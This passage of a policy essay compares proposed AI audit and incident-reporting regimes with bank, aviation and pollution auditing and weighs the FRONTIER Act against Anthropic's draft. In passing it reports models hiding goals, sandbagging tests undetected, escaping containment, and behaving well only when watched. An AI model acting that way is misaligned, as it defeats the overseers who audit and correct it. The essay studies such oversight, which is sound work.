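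Even so, readers of METR's November report are better off than the regulators who read PwC's report on Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi, because METR lists the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, while PwC's report gave no sign that anything was missing. METR has also criticized Anthropic while depending on it for access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

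Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. He is right about the authority. A bank can't ask an examiner to leave, and although fees from banks fund the OCC, each bank pays according to its size, whatever the examiners find. METR's published criticism suggests that he goes too far in dismissing METR. But METR hasn't yet had to report something that would cost Anthropic billions of dollars, such as a reason to withdraw its best model.

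Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. In the earlier rule for auditors, the future profit from a client made auditors slower to report problems. An unpaid evaluator may value its access in the same way, because it would have much less to study without it. Payment adds to the pressure. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

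### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a much larger role for outside auditors. They would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against outside standards. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, how it protects its model weights and how it makes decisions about safety. Their findings would expire when the underlying facts changed, since a verdict on a model may be out of date within weeks.

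The proposal uses four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much trust an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require auditors to take even less on trust, but neither is feasible yet.

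A similar label would help readers of a bank's independent test. A reader of a clean report on TD Bank couldn't have known whether the tester had traced payments into the monitoring software or had only read that the software covered them. Under the levels, an auditor would have to say which it had done.

Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4, so for now a determined liar could still fool them. Financial auditors have the same weakness. In 2024 the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported that external audits first uncovered only 3 percent of the workplace frauds it studied, while tips first uncovered 43 percent. U.S. Bank's false minutes and TD's wrong coverage reports also misled people whose job was to check. Audits are better at finding honest mistakes and neglected work than things people deliberately hide.

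Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. They also propose standard contracts, which would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. The paper calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of its co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might gain work if governments adopted the plan. The plan therefore deserves careful examination, though these co-authors are also among the people who know most about how developers restrict evaluators.

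### Reputation and licenses

Defenders of the present system can reply that an auditor's business depends on its credibility, so it should refuse to risk its name for one client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost most of its clients within months in 2002, after its work for the bankrupt energy company Enron led to criminal charges. The argument applies particularly well to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies, because its work would be worth little to the public if nobody believed it.

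But a firm's reputation with the public matters less if the companies it reviews are its customers. A bank that expects trouble may prefer a consultant known for agreeing to soften its wording. Deloitte's $10 million penalty was roughly what its global network earned every three hours. IBM agreed to buy Promontory in September 2016, about a year after Promontory's settlement. Andersen's collapse shows that an auditor can lose its reputation, but only after a public disaster, and in AI that might be the disaster the auditor should have prevented.

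A license, like the one an IVO could lose under the FRONTIER Act, gives the state a way to act sooner. Gujarat's auditors needed licenses too, but they still gave clean readings to most of the violators they measured. American accounting firms face a stricter regime and know that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board may inspect their audits of listed companies. Even so, the board found that 46 percent of the audits it inspected in 2023, and 39 percent in 2024, lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. The board tends to pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and the inspections may explain part of the improvement.

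A regulator may also hesitate to revoke a license when there are few other auditors. After Andersen collapsed, only four big accounting firms remained. In 2005 one of them, KPMG, admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters and paid $456 million, but prosecutors agreed to defer the charges. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of reducing the four firms to three. If there were three IVOs and a regulator revoked one's license, the other two would have to take over its clients, and each client would need a new report within six months.

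## How an AI audit regime could be designed to avoid these failures

Some of the choices that damaged bank monitoring are decades old, such as punishing banks only for failing to report suspicious activity and letting them pick their own reviewers. AI rules are new enough to avoid these mistakes. But no country has yet run a full AI audit regime, so the evidence for most alternatives comes from banking, a few experiments and other industries.

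### Separating urgent reports from routine ones

FinCEN receives about 13,000 suspicious activity reports a day, and the few urgent ones look much like the rest. An AI law could avoid this problem by listing a few urgent events, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself to outside computers, and requiring developers to report those within hours. Developers would record everything else in a log and send it every three months in a standard format. Officials could search the log for patterns without reading every entry.

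American drug companies already have to report serious and unexpected side effects of approved drugs within 15 days, while they save most other side effects for periodic reports. But companies can send too many urgent reports, too. Food and Drug Administration reviewers checked a random sample of 160 urgent reports from 2015 about experimental cancer drugs and found only 22 informative. Many companies had reported single cases with little evidence that the drug was to blame, much as nervous banks report customers they barely suspect.

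A list of urgent events therefore needs clear limits, including examples of what a developer need not report. Those limits are hard to write. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

With a narrow channel, though, a strange event that later turns out to matter might sit in the quarterly log for three months. Whether a narrow channel is worse than a wide one depends on how many people are available to read the reports.

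### An incident desk with ten analysts

Suppose a government office employs ten analysts, who each spend six hours a day reviewing reports. A proper review takes 150 minutes, so together they can complete 24 a day. Developers send 20 a day, or 5,000 a year, and the analysts find all 50 that describe serious dangers.

After a scandal, the government broadens the definition of an incident, and developers start sending 60 reports a day. The reports cover 75 serious dangers a year. The analysts still review only 24 reports a day, in the order they arrive, so the backlog grows by 36 a day.

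The office could instead spend five minutes sorting each report, which would leave time for 22 full reviews a day. Suppose the sorting picks out 90 percent of the serious dangers.

| | Narrow definition | Loose definition | Loose definition with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a day | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Full reviews the office can do in a day | 24 | 24 | 22 |
| Reports awaiting review after a year (250 working days) | 0 | 9,000 | 0, with 9,500 set aside in a log |
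| Serious dangers reported in the year | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Serious dangers reviewed in the year | 50 | 30 | About 68 |

Without sorting, developers disclose 25 more dangers under the looser definition, but the office reviews 20 fewer. A report that arrives at the end of the year waits another 18 months for review. Restoring the old definition would stop the backlog from growing, but the analysts would have time for only four extra reviews a day and would need nine years to clear it. To avoid the backlog without sorting, the office would have needed 25 analysts from the start.

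These numbers are invented, but the volume is plausible. The Institute for Law and AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* cites an Axios report that investigators at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere are looking into tens of thousands of cases of worrying behavior by frontier models.

This design depends on the reports being sorted correctly, which the office can't easily check. If an analyst reviewed 250 randomly chosen reports from the log, the chance of finding even one of the seven or eight dangers in it would be less than one in five, so the office would learn almost nothing from finding none.

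### Testing with planted cases

The office could test its sorting by slipping in 50 realistic fake reports of serious dangers. If analysts sent 45 of them for full review, the detection rate for dangers of that kind would be about 90 percent.

Airport security shows how different a detection rate can be from a count of detections. In 2014 American screeners found a record 2,212 guns in carry-on bags. The next year, news organizations reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Nobody could have inferred this failure rate from the number of guns found, because nobody knew how many the screeners had missed.

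Researchers have also tested firms covered by AML rules with fake customers. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to keep their ownership secret and sent more than 7,400 emails to companies that set up other companies. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification. An examiner sampling those firms' files could have seen only customers the firms had accepted and documented.

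A regulator could test an AI company's screening of its users in the same way. Suppose it plants 200 conversations in which a scripted user plans an attack, and 20,000 harmless ones by imaginary novelists and history students. One company flags 150 attackers and 20 harmless users. A second flags 190 attackers and 2,000 harmless users. The second company catches more attackers, but it also wrongly flags a tenth of the harmless users. If a company with 1.2 billion users wrongly flagged a tenth of them, it would have 120 million innocent people to review. If the regulator scored both missed attackers and false flags, companies would gain nothing by flagging everyone. They might also feel less need to file doubtful reports to prove their vigilance, though this is an inference from banking.

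A regulator could test auditors on models with deliberately planted flaws before licensing them, and repeat the test each year. In March 2025 Anthropic described an exercise of this kind, in which it had trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data. In a harder exercise published that December, the UK AI Security Institute had some models deliberately do badly on tests, and its auditors couldn't reliably tell which ones.

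Realistic planted cases are expensive to make, and someone has to stop companies from reporting the fake attackers to the police. Companies may also learn to recognize the planted cases, so the regulator would have to keep writing new ones. More fundamentally, planted cases test only for dangers that somebody thought of, so a company could find every scripted shooter and still miss a kind of attack that no one had imagined. That is a good reason to combine planted cases with reports of real incidents, but ordinary inspections also miss dangers nobody thought of, and they don't produce a detection rate.

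### Hiring the staff first

Germany moved its financial intelligence unit to a new agency before that agency had enough people or working software, and the unit was still struggling with a backlog five years later. An AI law could delay the duty to report until the receiving office has a minimum number of trained analysts, a secure way to receive files, and the power to demand logs and question employees.

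Twenty-five analysts at $400,000 each, including overhead, would cost $10 million a year, which isn't much by the industry's standards. The FRONTIER Act's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, would have authorized $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing center. It would also have let the center pay critical technical experts more, according to Roll Call.

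A duty that starts only when an office is ready may never start, because an administration that disliked the law could refuse to hire anyone. Congress could guard against this by setting a date by which the duty must start and requiring developers to keep full records from the day the law passed. If the office opened late, its analysts could still investigate what had happened in the meantime.

Germany's experience shows what can happen when staff are hired too late, but it doesn't prove that hiring them first would have been enough. The number of reports kept increasing, and an AI office that started with plenty of staff could also fall behind if its workload grew.

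### What aviation does with near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident can report it to NASA within ten days. Analysts with aviation experience read the report, call the pilot if they need to know more, and remove the names. The FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it in some other way, but it normally won't fine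 the pilot or suspend the license. That protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years.

NASA sends warnings about urgent hazards to people who can fix them and publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter. It has received more than two million reports. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can subpoena evidence.

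Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but better engines, cockpit warning systems and training also contributed, and nobody has isolated the effect of the reports. The system has also been hard to copy. England's health service built a similar database that grew to collect about two million reports a year. Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in both fields, argued in 2016 that health care had focused on collecting many reports and neglected the investigation that made them useful in aviation.

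AI has no shortage of near misses, but in other ways it is less suited to such a system:

- **Who reports.** In aviation, the person who made the mistake reports it and gets the protection. Under the AI laws, the company reports. An engineer who reports something that her employer wants to hide needs protection from being fired more than protection from a fine.
- **Who shares the risk.** Airlines fly the same aircraft to the same airports, so one airline's lesson usually helps the others. AI developers may have to reveal valuable training methods to explain an incident.
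- **What counts as an accident.** A pilot rarely plans to fly too low. A developer may release a model it knows to be unreliable because a competitor is about to release one, and it shouldn't be able to buy immunity by reporting the result.
- **How the fix works.** If a developer trains a model not to escape from tests, the model may stop trying, or it may learn to try only when it seems that nobody is watching. Either way, the number of reports falls.

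A cautious incident-reporting program for AI would protect a developer from fines over an unintentional incident if it reported promptly, handed over its logs and fixed the problem by an agreed date. A repeat of the same incident would get no protection. The office that received the reports would have to be separate from the one that imposed fines, as in aviation, where NASA collects safety reports and the FAA penalizes violations. Critics could fairly object that this would let rich companies avoid penalties for careless work. But the government might never otherwise hear of an incident inside a developer's own data center, so it would be giving up fines it had little chance of collecting.

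### Telling reporters what was useful

NASA's newsletter also shows pilots that someone reads their reports. Banks rarely learn whether anyone reads theirs, so they can't tell which kinds to send more of. An AI law could require the receiving office to answer every report within 60 days, saying whether it was useful, repeated known information, or lacked a particular detail.

In the example of the ten analysts, answering 5,000 reports a year at ten minutes each would take about half of one analyst's time. The best evidence that answering reports would help is the improvement NCMEC saw in child-safety reports from Amazon AI Services and X.AI, although bad publicity may have caused some of that improvement.

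Feedback on police referrals is riskier, because an answer about one user might reveal an investigation. The police could instead tell a company how many of its referrals in the past year they considered credible, which would help it set a threshold for making them. Feedback on models has a different risk, since a developer might learn which details make officials ask questions and leave them out of later reports.

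### Assigning auditors and paying them from a pool

Random assignment, pooled payment and rechecks made pollution auditors in Gujarat far more honest. An AI regulator could charge the largest developers a fee, assign each an auditor for three years and have a second auditor repeat part of the work. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the pool would have $50 million. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as very large only if it has spent at least $10 billion over three years, so the fee would be at most 0.3 percent of its average yearly spending on AI.

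Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a good case for letting developers choose their auditors. He expects competition to attract talented engineers to auditing, and reputation to motivate them to do excellent work. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that the government can't run the safety tests itself because they don't exist yet.

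Both arguments support using private auditors more than they support letting developers choose their own. King writes that no developer would want an auditor known for being slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but a developer might also avoid an auditor known for finding expensive problems, as some banks' consultants evidently understood. Auditors could instead compete for assignments from the regulator, which would give more work to those who found the most planted faults.

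Assigning auditors to companies has drawbacks. A new auditor might need months to learn how a company works, and every change of auditor lets more people see the company's secrets. Assignment is also hard to enact. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain complex bonds, after agencies paid by the bonds' sellers had given high ratings to bad mortgages. Negotiators replaced the plan with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the plan.

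An assignment system could also provide an auditor for a developer that no auditor wants. In France, a person or business that a bank has turned away can ask the central bank, the Banque de France, to name a bank that must provide a basic account. Similarly, licenses could require AI auditors to accept the developers assigned to them, with extra money from the pool for difficult ones. An auditor could still refuse a developer that withheld records, but it would have to tell the regulator why, which would alert the regulator to a possible problem.

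Guaranteeing audits would let a reckless developer get a respectable auditor's name on its reports, but the auditor could write in those reports that the developer's safeguards were inadequate.

### Reasons and appeals for refused users

American lenders must tell applicants why they were denied credit, and people can dispute errors in their credit files. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, about one in five participants found an error that a credit bureau corrected after a dispute. Most of those errors would presumably have remained if people had no right to see their files.

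An AI company could likewise tell a banned biologist that it had closed her account over questions about viruses, and let her show where she works. Suppose a company bans 50,000 users a month, one in ten of them appeals, and each appeal takes 15 minutes to review. The company would need about eight reviewers. It could publish the share of appeals it granted for each type of ban, which would show where its software made the most mistakes.

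A company that revealed which sentence had triggered a ban would help attackers avoid the next one, so it should give only the general reason. In a few cases, such as when a user is under police investigation, it might have to give no reason.

An appeal also doesn't help a user whom a company drops because checking her costs too much. Companies could reduce that cost by sharing a verification service. If confirming a researcher's identity and workplace cost $150 and five companies accepted the result, each would pay $30, and a $100 subscription could then be worth keeping. But a mistake by the service could exclude someone from all five companies, so it would need its own appeals process. No one has published good evidence on how appeals or shared verification work for AI users, and the case for both is inferred from credit and banking.

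### Two bills against the list

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the draft that Anthropic circulated contains most of these protections.

| Protection | Best evidence for it | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent channel | Drug safety | Yes, separate from quarterly summaries | Yes, for evaluators' warnings |
| Staff and powers first | Germany's FIU | No funding; limited powers | Commerce must persuade a court before blocking a model |
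| Planted cases | Airport security; exercises with AI models | Not required, but regulations could add them | Commerce couldn't require them |
| Assigned, pooled auditors | Gujarat's factories | No; developers choose licensed IVOs | No; developers choose evaluators, who certify themselves |
| Feedback to reporters | Child-safety reports | No | None reported |
| Appeals for refused users | Credit files | No | None reported |
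| Fallback auditor | French bank accounts | No | None reported |

The FRONTIER Act does best on the first row. It would require large developers to summarize the risks of their internal models every three months, separately from the 72-hour incident reports. Its main weakness is that it doesn't define "loss of control," so trivial reports could fill the 72-hour channel.

The bill wouldn't let the government subpoena a developer, but the U.S. House of Representatives text offers a partial substitute for the largest developers. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment and demand the unredacted file behind it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as the second technicians did in Gujarat. But the text is unclear on whether the Under Secretary could choose a different IVO for the recheck, and an IVO is unlikely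 to expose its own mistakes.

The same power could be used to check whether a developer had fixed a problem, which supervisors failed to do firmly enough at TD Bank. However, the bill sets no penalty for failing to make a recommended fix. A developer could be fined for lying about its plans, but if it was honest and kept missing deadlines, the government's main remedy would be an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophe.

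Another clause, which exempts IVOs that had already warned of a fault, might encourage them to report too much. The exemption is fair to a careful IVO, but it also gives a nervous one a reason to list 300 possible faults so that whatever goes wrong is on the list. This would be defensive filing by auditors, and it could make the important warnings hard to find. The Under Secretary could reduce the problem by making IVOs rank their findings and by counting only prominent warnings in their favor. There is no evidence yet that IVOs would behave this way, but banks did when the law gave them a similar incentive.

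Timing is another weakness. The largest developers would have to retain an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client, so an IVO that could take only one client would set the deadline for all of them. If nobody qualified for a license, the requirement would never take effect, yet the bill's override of state laws has no delayed start date. The bill lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees only to cover the cost of registering them, so the fees couldn't pay for the incident desk.

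The bill also borrows little from aviation. It promises confidentiality, but state attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and could sue developers for breaking the reporting rules. Nothing in the text stops officials from using an honest report against the company that sent it. Members of the public, in principle including employees, could also submit reports, but the bill doesn't protect employees from being fired for doing so. From 2028 the Under Secretary would send Congress an anonymized yearly summary of incidents. Developers might learn something from the summary, but not whether their own reports were useful.

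Anthropic's draft is weaker on auditors. Hashim notes that under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, so it couldn't make them pass a test with planted faults. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available." Consultants' work for banks gives this prediction some support. As a side effect, a developer would seldom need a fallback, because it could almost always find somebody willing to register.

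Mowshowitz argues that under the draft, an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. The department would then have to prove its case to a court that owed no deference to it or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

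The draft is better than FRONTIER in some places. Hashim credits it with good rules on company security and ways of handling models that escape containment, which FRONTIER covers less fully. The draft grew out of a framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, which proposed public risk reports at least every six months and no legal immunity for developers that complied. Quartz (2026) reported that fines under the framework would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Such fines are harder for a giant company to ignore than FRONTIER's $1 million a day, but without clear limits on what to report, they could also lead companies to file too many defensive reports. The framework gave developers 15 days to report a model that had subverted its controls, according to gentic.news, compared with three days under FRONTIER.

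In the reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino wrote that the company wants its revised draft to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. A state could then require planted tests or assign auditors even if the Commerce Department couldn't. But developers might face different auditors in different states, which supporters of a federal law want to avoid.
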